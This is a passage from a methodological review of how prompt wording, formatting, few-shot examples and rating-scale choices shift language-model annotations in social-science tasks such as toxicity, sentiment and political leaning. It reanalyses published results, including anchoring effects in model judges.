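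The study's first version, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), gives detailed results for the three oldest models. Its concise prompts come closest to a test of wording alone, because GPT-3 shortened each prompt by about half and the researchers checked that no information was lost. On toxicity, the shorter prompts lowered agreement with the human labels from 85% to 78% for PaLM 2 and from 73% to 69% for GPT-3.5. On the sentiment of film reviews, they raised it from 51% to 56% for PaLM 2 and from 39% to 43% for GPT-3.5.

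Asking for an explanation had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 labelled 34% more content as neutral when it also had to explain its answer, and its agreement with the human labels on film reviews fell from 46% to 36%. A researcher who asked for explanations only to check the model's work would also change the distribution of sentiment labels.

Unusable answers were a problem in that study but have since largely disappeared. Falcon-7B gave a usable answer for fewer than half of the tweets about rumours, whereas only one of the 756,000 responses in Reiter and colleagues' experiment was unusable.

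### One question or two?

Questionnaire designers often split a difficult question into simpler ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did this when they had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments about immigration, collected from the accounts of six political parties. One prompt asked directly whether a comment was anti-immigrant. The other asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants disparagingly. With the second prompt, a comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

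With the direct question, 30.2% of the comments were labelled anti-immigrant, compared with 21.8% with the two-part version. The rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party, and the order of the parties stayed the same. Each comment was run only once per prompt, at temperature 0, but variation between runs alone is very unlikely to produce so large a shift in one direction across 26,000 comments.

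It is less clear that the split caused the shift, because the two prompts also define the construct differently. The direct prompt counts "opposition towards immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, or immigration policies", while the second part of the two-part prompt asks how the comment portrays the people. A comment that attacks the government's asylum policy without mentioning asylum seekers fits the first definition but probably not the second. The direct prompt is also in English, whereas the two-part prompt has German guidelines and asks for a short reason for each answer.

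Hakimi and colleagues attribute the change to the separate questions. They think the direct question let the model take a shortcut, where words about immigration and a negative tone were enough for the label. The results by topic fit this explanation, as the anti-immigrant rate fell from 62% to 34% among comments about welfare and economic competition. But the results would fit a narrower definition just as well, because complaints about welfare spending are often complaints about policy.

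Agreement with the human majority rose from 77% to 84% on 1,200 comments that several people had labelled. The labellers had answered the same two questions under the same guidelines, so a model with the same instructions had an advantage. The result supports giving models and people the same task. It doesn't show that the two-part version captures hostility to immigrants better than the direct question does.

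The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of prompt. Given the two-part prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6% of the comments anti-immigrant, almost the same rate as GPT-5.2 given the direct question. Turning off Qwen's reasoning raised the rate only to 32.0%.

### Formatting and the length of the instructions

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, accuracy under the best and worst formats differed by up to 76 percentage points. Models remained sensitive to formatting even when they were larger, were given more examples or had additional training to follow instructions. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

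Some of this sensitivity probably came from prompts that barely stated the task. Many studies used prompts from the time of GPT-3, which might consist of the text followed by the word "Sentiment:". A model that continues this with "The review is favourable" may have understood the text but has not given a permitted label. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares these prompts with short instructions that name the task and the labels. The instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation between prompts.

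*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) went much further and used three whole codebooks from economics experiments. One was for deciding whether players in a game about a common fund had made a promise in their chat messages. The other two were for rating how many steps ahead a player reasoned about the other players. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models either a one-line instruction or the full codebook of 1,000 to 1,500 words, and varied the presentation of both.

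The next table counts the comparisons in which changing the presentation significantly altered accuracy (p < 0.001). The counts are calculated from the shares that Çelebi and Penczynski publish for each model.

| What changed | One-line instruction | Full codebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headings, bullet points or plain text | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Sentence describing the task, or an expert role for the model | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

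The effects that remained with the full codebook were small for GPT-5.4, the strongest model. Three of them were gains of 2.8 to 3.6 percentage points, all from a sentence that named the type of game. That sentence adds a little information, so it is more than a change of style. Rewording the codebook by translating it into Turkish or German and back into English changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model when the prompt contained no examples.

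These results are good evidence that detailed instructions reduce sensitivity to presentation, and that many early findings came from weak models and vague prompts. But the experiment can easily miss changes in individual labels. It compares how often two prompts give the right label, so flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out, just as flips in opposite directions do in a prevalence estimate.

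The choice of texts also favours stable labels. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only texts on which two human labellers agreed, because they needed a correct answer to score against. On the promise task, the labellers' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, so the excluded messages include many that are open to interpretation. The researchers call their material a best case, with precise codebooks, a narrow vocabulary and a complete description of the game, and they expect tweets and interviews to be harder.

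Labels were less stable in studies with more contested material. Reiter and colleagues used instructions of about 500 tokens, with definitions and an example, but changing the layout still shifted the measured prevalence of hate speech by more than ten points for some models. Weng and colleagues also gave their judges complete policies, but moving the exceptions to the front still changed some labels. Full instructions apparently do more to keep labels stable when headings and bullet points change than when the structure of the task or the order of the rules changes.

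### Which changes move labels most?

The studies measure different things, such as accuracy, prevalence or the probability of one answer, so their effects can be ranked only roughly. Changing what the model has to judge has the largest effect. When Camuffo and colleagues replaced the investor in their question with the founder of the startup, the probability of the answer changed by 15.8 percentage points. The difference between the founder and an environmental activist was 85.1 points. An activist may have good reasons to judge a business differently, so the model could be right to change its answer. Still, a role that a researcher adds to the prompt as a formality can decide the result.

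Changing the definitions in a prompt can also change the labels. The results from the two TikTok prompts differ by about eight points, perhaps largely because their definitions differ. For GPT-3.5, adding definitions of the nine news frames raised agreement with the human labels from 53% to 68%. Such changes give the model information it lacked or move the boundary between labels.

The effect of layout varies widely between models. In an experiment by Reiter and colleagues, no single layout change shifted GPT-5.4's results by more than 3.6 points on either construct, but Mistral Large 3's shifted by up to 11.7 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by up to 20. The difference between two models on the same prompt can be larger than any of these shifts.

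Rewordings that keep the meaning generally change labels less, and formatting changes them least, at least with capable models and full instructions. The effect of wording is harder to rank than that of formatting. A harmless-looking change can matter a great deal for a particular text, as in the shifts of up to 28 points for one pair of businesses. Across whole collections, the average effect seems much smaller. For example, Weng and colleagues found an excess flip rate of at most 8% for any judge.

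### Do contested tasks move more than factual ones?

Direct evidence is mixed on whether labels are less stable when people disagree about the answer, partly because few studies include both disputed tasks and tasks with clear answers. Reiter and colleagues tested only offensive language and hate speech, and they note that their estimates may not apply to tasks with clear answers.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether four families of models gave the same answers when the wording, framing or format of the prompt changed. Some questions had fixed answers and came from three tests of knowledge. Others asked about opinions and values and came from collections such as the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Robustness differed significantly between the two kinds of question, but the size of the difference depended strongly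 on what the researchers changed in the prompt. The models were also answering for themselves, which is a different task from labelling someone else's text.

The evidence is clearer for individual texts than for whole tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models, three doctoral students in political science and 165 crowd workers labelled texts from 14 published studies with the same codebooks. The models disagreed far more on the texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among the students and among the more capable models. These results concern disagreement between models, and the texts whose labels change when one model gets a different prompt may not be the same ones. They plausibly often are, since texts that divide models are likely to lie near the decision boundary.

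Labels can depend heavily on the prompt even when the construct is uncontested. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment, giving GPT-5.4 the full codebook raised its accuracy from about 48% to 81% on strategic reasoning, but only from 73% to 74% on promises. The model already had a usable notion of a promise from its training (its prior), but apparently no good notion of the economists' levels of reasoning. Levels of reasoning are more precisely defined than promises, but their labels depended far more on whether the prompt included the definition.

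A new prompt sometimes changes a model's labels more on topics where people mostly agree than on topics that divide them. Among the TikTok comments, human labellers agreed in only 61% of comparisons on border control. GPT-5.2 labelled these comments anti-immigrant more often than the humans did, and the gap hardly changed between the direct question (45 percentage points) and the two-part version (49 points). On comments that expressed blunt rejection, where people agreed in 92% of comparisons, the same change of prompt reduced the gap from 32 points to zero. Both topics contain few comments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

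## How much do labels depend on the examples shown?

A researcher who adds labelled examples to a prompt has to decide how many to show, which texts to use, whose labels to attach and what order to list them in. When people disagree about the construct, choosing an example's label also means choosing between their views. The tweet about German tourists could be labelled offensive, as the majority voted, or inoffensive, as two of the five workers thought, and each label would give the model a different hint about what counts as offensive.

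### How many examples?

Labels usually change most when a prompt goes from no examples to a few. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) had six open models label social media posts from five English collections as sexist, hateful or offensive. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in three sizes each, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Without examples, the average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) was 0.57. With 20 examples, ten per label, it was 0.67 to 0.68, depending on which examples the prompt contained and their order.

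Part of this gain came from correctly formatted answers rather than better judgments of toxicity. Answers in the wrong format counted as the negative label, such as "not offensive". Without examples, Qwen2.5-72B used the wrong format for up to 84% of the posts, and the examples apparently taught it the right one. Llama 3 70B, the best model on average, improved much less, from 0.69 to between 0.70 and 0.72.

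*AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace human labellers, varied the number of randomly chosen examples from 0 to 15 on five datasets. In most cases the test statistic changed little beyond three to five examples. Exceptions included two Gemini models that kept improving up to 15 examples on one dataset.

### Which texts?

Muscato and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples on the three collections described earlier (tweets about Brexit, offensive tweets and conversations with chatbots). They gave four open models with seven or eight billion parameters one example per label. They chose examples that resembled the text to be labelled, examples on which human labellers disagreed most, or the similar examples with the most disagreement. They compared each model's probabilities for the two labels with the split of the human votes, mainly using the Jensen–Shannon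 divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

Choosing examples by both similarity and disagreement brought the models closest to the human votes, mainly when they had to predict the individual votes or their split. Choosing by disagreement alone gave inconsistent results, though the paper gives no figures for them. The researchers suspect that the most contested texts are too ambiguous to learn from.

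Even well-chosen examples did not help much. On the offensive tweets, the best divergence was 0.14 without examples and 0.18 with them, and on the other two collections it was the same either way. When the models had to predict the split of votes directly, examples often made the predictions worse. They raised cross-entropy, an error measure, from 0.32 to 1.25 on the offensive tweets and from 0.52 to 0.97 on the Brexit tweets, and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.39 on the chatbot conversations. Even without examples, the models kept returning a few standard splits, such as 90% to 10%.

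Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco also selected examples by disagreement, but included moderately contested ones. They used a program to estimate how uncertain each text's correct label was, based on each labeller's votes and reliability. The uncertainty was measured as entropy, from 0 (certain) to 0.69 (both labels equally likely). One set of examples contained the texts with the highest entropy, another contained texts close to the median, and a third was random. They showed each set both with all the negative examples first and in shuffled order. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the six models and five collections, calculated from the published scores.

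| Examples | Negative examples first | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy near the median | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Highest entropy | 0.667 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.673 | 0.675 |

The paper concludes that examples near the median generally work best, but they beat random ones by no more than 0.01. The ranking also varies by dataset, with the most contested examples doing best on the Brexit tweets and random ones doing best on posts from the social network Gab.

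The paper calls the texts near the median "ambiguous", which is misleading for most of the collections. On four of the five, the median entropy is about 0.07 or lower, so the program gave its label for a text at the median a probability of at least 98%. Only the collection on sexism has a high median (0.65). The researchers chose the texts separately for each label, and toxic texts tend to be more contested, so some examples may have been more ambiguous than these medians suggest. On most collections, however, the result mildly favours using ordinary texts with fairly clear labels as examples.

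Examples similar to the text being labelled help much more when there is a large stock of labelled texts. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. Each collection came with a codebook and between 4,700 and 21,000 labelled texts. For each new text, software added the 8 to 20 most similar labelled texts to the prompt. For Mistral-7B, an open model, this raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on political violence and from 0.40 to 0.55 on manifestos, but barely changed it on protests. Random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons.

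A simple vote among the retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved 93% of this gain on political violence and 75% on manifestos. Labels produced with retrieved examples therefore depend heavily on whoever labelled those examples.

### What if the researcher had drawn other examples?

Researchers often pick examples at random, so another random set would have been just as defensible. This choice can greatly affect accuracy on tasks with correct answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested five examples, one at a time, on one collection of questions about videos, and accuracy ranged from 53% to 71%. The model was 16 points more accurate with the first example than with none, but the average gain across all five was 6 points and not statistically significant. Accuracy differed by only about 4 points between sets of several examples, excluding one set that the paper treats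 as an artefact.

*TraceLLM* (2026), a study of linking software requirements to one another and to other documents, used five random sets of examples and ran each one five times. This design separates the effect of the examples from ordinary variation between runs. Some sets improved on the zero-shot result and others made it worse.

Hardly any published work seems to measure how much current models' labels on contested questions change when the examples are redrawn at random. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, drew three random sets of examples for labelling emotions, and the labels differed noticeably between sets even at temperature 0. But their models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and three sets are too few to estimate how much the labels vary. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco report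 a single random selection of examples per collection. A researcher who labels toxicity with a current model and five random examples therefore has no good published estimate of how much the results would change with five others.

### Does the order matter?

In the experiment by Muscato and colleagues, the order of the examples made little difference. They listed the examples either at random or from the least to the most contested, and the best divergence changed by 0.01 at most. But this was a weak test, because with one example per label there were only two examples to put in order.

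With 20 examples, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco found that order had little effect on average but a large effect in some cases. Their F1 scores also make it possible to work out how many posts a model labelled as toxic. When there are two labels,

share labelled toxic = (1 − F1 of the negative label) / (1 − macro-F1) − share labelled toxic by humans

In the offensiveness dataset, the human majority called a third of the tweets offensive. Llama 3 8B called 53% offensive when the examples were near the median and the negative (inoffensive) ones came first, and 76% when the same 20 examples were shuffled. Unusable answers, which count as inoffensive, may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3 70B, the same shuffling raised the share only from 49% to 55%. The 53% is calculated from the 8B model's macro-F1 of 0.690 and its F1 of 0.733 for the negative label: (1 − 0.733) / (1 − 0.690) − 0.333 = 0.53.

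The paper links which order works better to model size. The smallest models did better with shuffled examples and the middle-sized ones with grouped examples, while the two largest differed from each other. Six models are too few to establish this pattern, and there is no obvious reason why it should hold.

### Whose labels?

Few-shot prompts usually show majority labels. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they should. Models labelled the emotions in Reddit comments and the moral values, such as loyalty or care, in other texts. Each prompt contained 45 examples. The texts and their order stayed fixed, while the labels came either from one labeller or from the majority. The paper then measured how well the model reproduced that labeller's labels, or the majority's, on new texts.

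Chochlakis and colleagues found that the majority's labels were among the hardest for models to reproduce, ranking on average in the 22nd percentile when compared with those of individual labellers. Showing models the correct labels in the examples also improved their match with the majority less than it improved their match with a typical individual. Models tended to match labellers who often disagreed with the majority more closely, and the examples tended to improve those matches more.

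The proposed explanation is that a majority vote mixes several people's standards. Different labellers may decide the outcome for different texts, so the examples follow no consistent rule. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from 11 labellers. Label frequency could also matter, since F1 tends to be lower for rare labels and a majority vote removes emotions that only one person noticed. The researchers conclude that majority voting explains only part of the models' poor performance on these tasks.

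Mishra and colleagues reassigned the definitions in the codebook so that each category had another category's definition. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B almost never followed the new definitions, with an F1 of about 0.02. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection.

Relabelled examples also lowered agreement with the human labels when the codebook in the prompt gave correct definitions that contradicted them. On political violence, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.46 for Mistral-7B and from 0.81 to 0.43 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. So a researcher who revises a definition but keeps the old examples may get labels that follow the old definition.

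### Examples that come with a score

Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after they added a single example with a score of 4 to the prompt of a judge that graded a financial advice assistant, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They then tested five judges on four collections of answers, using a scale from 1 to 5. They varied the prompt by reordering the descriptions of the five scores, replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals, or adding a reference answer.

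The next table shows how many scores changed compared with the standard prompt, as a range over all judges and collections. The last column shows in how many of ten combinations of judge and collection the rank correlation with human scores rose. It covers only the two collections that have human scores.

| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed | Agreement with people rose in |
| --- | --- | --- |
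| Descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 20–46% | 8 of 10 |
| Descriptions in random order | 19–39% | 3 of 10 |
| Letters E to A instead of 1 to 5 | 18–37% | 5 of 10 |
| Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5 | 16–52% | 3 of 10 |

Changing the layout altered many individual scores without making them clearly better or worse. Agreement with people rose in 19 of 40 cases, and in all but one case it changed by less than 0.05. Listing the best score first seems to help slightly.

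A reference answer worth 5 points changed more scores, between 35% and 49%, and the new scores generally agreed better with people. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on the two collections was 0.57 and 0.55 with the standard prompt, and 0.60 and 0.63 in a version with the reference answer. That version also took the majority of three runs, so the reference answer may not explain all of the improvement. When the reference answer was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give other answers similar scores.

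The study did not measure how often labels change when the same prompt is rerun, so all these percentages are too high by an unknown amount. This matters least for the reference answer. Unlike an ordinary few-shot example, the reference answer answers the same question as the answer being graded, so it shows the judge what a good answer contains.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested the more usual kind of example, a scored answer to a different question. The judges scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10, and a judgement counted as correct if the best answer alone had the highest score. One scored example raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 71.7% to between 72% and 74%. An example from another category of question helped as much as one from the same category. When the researchers averaged eight scores per answer, accuracy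 was 81.5% and the example no longer made a difference.

This suggests that a scored example mainly makes a noisy judge more consistent. But the test doesn't measure shifts that affect all four answers equally, and such shifts could still change how many answers reach a fixed pass mark.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A judge's prompt can also include an earlier score by accident, because software that sends a rejected text back for revision may leave the score in the prompt for the next judgement. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such scores by having eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts stated that the text was a revision and gave its attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information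 about the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when this information was present. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for two of the three Llama models. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain these drops, because each combination of model, text, prompt and temperature had 100 calls.

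It is less clear that the earlier score itself caused the drop. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the extra information, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered the result about as much as one of 3.9, so the model may have reacted to the text having failed before. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose with the earlier score, so the number can matter too.

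The reference answer had improved agreement with people, but these earlier judgements reduced it. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages that people had already sorted into the same three categories. On 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included an earlier, wrong label. Warning the model to disregard such information removed the loss. In a test with scores, the same warning did not reduce the shift, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made it larger. The reliable solution is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

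### Do models ignore the examples?

Other experiments suggest that examples hardly matter, at least for emotion and morality. In a 2024 study, Chochlakis and colleagues showed five models between 5 and 25 example texts labeled with their emotions. As a control, they gave each example text another text's labels. The control prompts still showed what kinds of text and label to expect, but not which texts express which emotion.

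When shown correct examples, the larger models gave labels closer to those from the control prompts than to the human labels. GPT-3.5 matched the human labels about equally well with correct and scrambled examples. The researchers conclude that the models relied mostly on their prior notion of each emotion, and they found that this prior had a stronger influence in larger models.

GPT-3.5 reproduced the labelling scheme in its prompt almost twice as well when the examples carried its own control labels as when they carried human labels. It could follow examples that matched the labels it would have given anyway.

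The study does not quite show that models repeat their zero-shot labels, because those labels resembled the few-shot labels less than the control labels did. The greater similarity to the control does not mean that the examples had no effect either. Two runs of the same model share its tendencies, while human labels of emotions are noisy, so a model's labels would probably resemble each other more than they resemble people's even if the model learned something from the examples. Stronger evidence that the examples had no effect is that including correct labels in them did not improve GPT-3.5's performance.

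Explaining the examples did not help the larger models either. In Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, experts wrote out the reasoning behind each example's emotion or moral-value labels. This clearly improved only the smallest model. The larger models gave similar labels even when the researchers scrambled both the reasoning and the labels in the examples. The test used only 100 texts per task, so it could have missed modest effects.

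Definitions often fail to override a model's prior too. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned the definitions in prompts without examples, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 3% to 13% of the texts and kept the original label for 21% to 56%. Llama 3.3 70B also kept the original label far more often than it followed the new definition. This is a harsh test, because a human coder who found the definition of a march under the name "rally" might well assume a misprint. The results show that models rely on what label names already mean, but the test doesn't cover definitions that only draw the boundary in an unusual place.

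### Do examples move the line or change the concept?

The two sets of results might be consistent if examples easily change how strictly a model applies a label but rarely change its criteria. After seeing examples, a model would then label more or fewer tweets offensive but rank them in much the same order from least to most offensive.

Some results fit this idea. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), small open models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The label of a single example often affected how frequently the models used each label. For two of the models on one dataset, the label distribution was further from the true one with any kind of single example than with none. The lower scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured also seem to reflect a stricter standard, though nobody checked whether the ranking of the texts stayed the same.

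The scores published by Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco allow a more direct check. From them one can calculate the hit rate, the share of offensive tweets (by majority vote) that the model labelled offensive, and the false alarm rate, the share of inoffensive tweets that it labelled offensive. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate strictness from the ability to tell two things apart, combines them as

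d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. If examples only make a model stricter or more lenient, the hit rate and false alarm rate rise or fall together and d′ stays about the same. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B on the offensive tweets.

| Examples | Labelled offensive | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
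| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47% | 84% | 28% | 1.6 |
| Near the median, negative first | 49% | 88% | 29% | 1.8 |
| Near the median, shuffled | 55% | 90% | 37% | 1.6 |
| Random, negative first | 58% | 93% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Random, shuffled | 58% | 92% | 42% | 1.6 |
| Most contested, negative first | 42% | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Most contested, shuffled | 40% | 71% | 25% | 1.2 |

Random examples made the model more likely to label a tweet offensive, raising the share from 47% to 58%, but hardly changed d′, which measures how well it separates offensive tweets from the rest. The same holds for two other collections. Depending on the examples, Llama 3 70B labelled between 40% and 53% of posts in one collection sexist, with d′ between 1.9 and 2.1. It labelled between 21% and 33% of the Gab posts hateful, with d′ between 1.6 and 1.8.

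The most contested tweets are an exception. With these as examples, the model missed many more offensive tweets, but its false alarm rate fell only slightly. Human votes on such tweets are nearly even, so their labels are close to arbitrary. These labels may have confused the model, as Chochlakis and colleagues would expect, or taught it a different notion of offensiveness. We cannot tell which from the scores.

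The calculation treats the majority vote as correct, counts unusable answers as inoffensive, and covers only one model from 2024 with one set of examples of each kind. Still, it shows that estimated prevalence can shift by more than ten points when the examples change, even if the model's accuracy looks stable.

Mishra and colleagues' results also limit the idea, because their relabelled examples changed more than strictness. The models started using the name of one category for another. But the categories stayed the same, and the retrieved examples were so similar to the new texts that copying their labels worked well. The experiment therefore shows that examples can change which name a model gives a concept. It is harder to tell whether they can teach a model an unfamiliar concept, such as one community's understanding of what counts as hateful. The best evidence that they can is that examples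 helped most with labellers whose views differed from the model's, though part of that effect may be that the model had more room to improve with these labellers.

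## How much do labels depend on the rating scale?

Toxicity, sentiment and political leaning come in degrees, so researchers often ask a model for a score instead of a category. Some toxicity studies use a scale from 0 to 1 with decimals, and others use whole numbers from 1 to 5. Converting the 1-to-5 scores to a 0-to-1 scale makes the two sets comparable only if a model would put the same text at the same relative position on both scales. Li, Dou and colleagues showed that the names of the scores and the order of their descriptions change many of a model judge's scores. The choice of numbers also changes many scores.

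### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues had five models from 2026 score 1,700 sentences from news articles for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. Each model scored every text on 16 scales, one for each combination of format (decimals allowed or whole numbers only), length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and sign (signed or unsigned). A signed scale has zero in the middle, such as −5 to +5, and an unsigned scale has no negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

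The researchers compared only scales that differ in a single feature, such as −5 to +5 with decimals and −5 to +5 in whole numbers. There are 40 such pairs. For each pair, they calculated two measures from the rescaled scores. Numerical sensitivity is the mean absolute difference between a text's scores on the two scales. Semantic sensitivity is a flip rate for categories. It sorts the rescaled scores into low (below 1/3), middle and high (above 2/3), and gives the share of texts that land in different categories on the two scales:

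semantic sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(z_i,s) ≠ g(z_i,t)]

Here z_i,s is the rescaled score of text i on scale s, and g returns the category of a score. The two measures can give conflicting results. A toxicity score that moves from 0.30 to 0.36 barely changes but goes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", while one that moves much further, from 0.70 to 0.95, stays in the top category.

| Feature changed | Average shift of the rescaled score | Texts that changed category |
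| --- | --- | --- |
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

These averages cover all tasks, models and prompts, but the results differed widely between constructs. Depending on the feature changed, 8% to 10% of the film reviews switched category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity. Reviews may be stable because most are clearly favourable or unfavourable, so their scores are far from the boundaries between categories. The choice of model mattered far less than the task.

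Detailed criteria did not reduce sensitivity to the rating scale. In half of the prompts, the researchers added a rubric that split each construct into four or five dimensions, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity. Sensitivity stayed within 0.007 of its value without the rubric. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment, by contrast, a full codebook made labels much less sensitive to presentation. A rubric describes what to look for in a text, but the model still has to turn its assessment into a number. The rubric prompts also asked for a score on every dimension, using the same scale as the final score, so any difficulty with the numbers could recur at each step.

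More reasoning helped only slightly. When the three open models used their highest reasoning level instead of their lowest, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for a change of sign and by 1.1 percentage points for a change of format. The share did not fall for a change in the number of scale points, and for Qwen it rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

Jo and colleagues don't report how often labels change when the same prompt is rerun. The open models ran at temperature 1, so part of every figure is ordinary variation between runs. For the film reviews, this variation could account for much of the 8% to 10%.

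### Why negative numbers make comments look more toxic

More comments fell in the top toxicity category when the scale included negative numbers, and chance variation cannot explain the difference. Among scales with decimals, 47% to 52% of comments were in the top category on the signed scales, compared with 12% to 22% on the unsigned scales.

Sentiment runs from negative to positive, so zero is a natural midpoint. Toxicity has no opposite and runs from none to a great deal. The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a text without any toxicity, which is −5 on a scale from −5 to +5. The models apparently used 0 for such texts instead. After rescaling, a 0 becomes

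(0 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.5

and the harmless comment counts as moderately toxic. A mildly rude comment with a score of 2 becomes 0.7 and counts as extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same two scores become 0 and 0.2, both in the lowest category.

Averaged over the three tasks, a change of sign altered the category of 24% of texts when the models could use decimals and 16% when they had to use whole numbers. The whole-number prompts also named the steps in between, such as "slightly toxic" and "strongly toxic". These names may have made it harder for the models to mistake the midpoint for the absence of toxicity, but the experiment did not test their effect separately.

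Comparing the models' ratings with human labels could lead a researcher to choose the wrong scale. The human labels put 43% of the same comments in the top category, which is closer to the models' results on the signed scales. But the human labels record the share of people who called a comment toxic, while the models had to rate how toxic it was. A comment that everybody finds mildly toxic therefore gets the highest possible human label. The closer match doesn't show that the signed scales worked better, and the rank correlation between the models' scores and the human labels was only 0.24 to 0.38.

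Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for constructs without an opposite, with the lowest number standing for absence. This is sound advice, and survey researchers see a similar problem with human respondents. But the evidence comes from only one such construct, toxicity, and other differences between it and the other two tasks could also play a role.

### How much of the change is rounding?

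A model that must answer in whole numbers has to round. If it would place a text at 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, it has to answer 0 or 1, and its score after rescaling to a 0 to 1 range moves from 0.7 to 0.5 or 1. This shift is not evidence of how well the model understands toxicity or sentiment.

Jo and colleagues did not separate rounding from other effects, but we can estimate its size roughly. Suppose that a model's decimal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that on the whole-number scale it only rounds them to the nearest point. With 3 points, the allowed values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so rounding moves a score by at most 0.25 and by 0.125 on average. Scores between 0.25 and 1/3 move from the low to the middle category, and scores between 2/3 and 0.75 move from high to middle, so 17% of scores change category. With 21 points, the steps and the average change are both ten times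 smaller.

| | Average shift from rounding alone | Average shift observed | Category changes from rounding alone | Category changes observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 0.125 | 0.146 | 17% | 18–20% |
| 21 points | 0.0125 | 0.078 | 2% | 18–20% |

The observed figures are the averages Jo and colleagues found when they switched between decimals and whole numbers. Rounding could account for most of the change on a 3-point scale, but on a 21-point scale it explains about a sixth of the average shift and a tenth of the category changes.

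The calculation for 3 points is only rough because real scores are not spread evenly. These models often gave whole numbers even when they could use decimals, so rounding changes their scores less than the table suggests. With 21 points, rounding can move a score by at most 0.025, however the scores are spread, so at least 0.053 of the average shift of 0.078 must have another cause. Possible causes include ordinary variation between runs and the names of the in-between steps, which appeared only in the prompts for whole numbers.

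Rounding alone can also change labels when the number of points changes. If evenly spread scores were rounded to 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, switching between two of these scales would move them by 0.087 on average and change the category of 13%. On whole-number scales, Jo and colleagues observed an average shift of 0.128, with 21.5% changing category. On scales with decimals, where rounding should not occur, the figures were still 0.068 and 14.9%.

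Some of the numerical shift also comes from the names of the end points. The lowest score meant "negative" on the 3-point sentiment scale but "very negative" on the 5-point scale, where "negative" was the second-lowest. A review that a model considers negative but not very negative therefore gets a rescaled score of 0 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second. Numerical sensitivity includes this shift of a quarter of the scale, even though the judgement is the same and the category is low on both scales.

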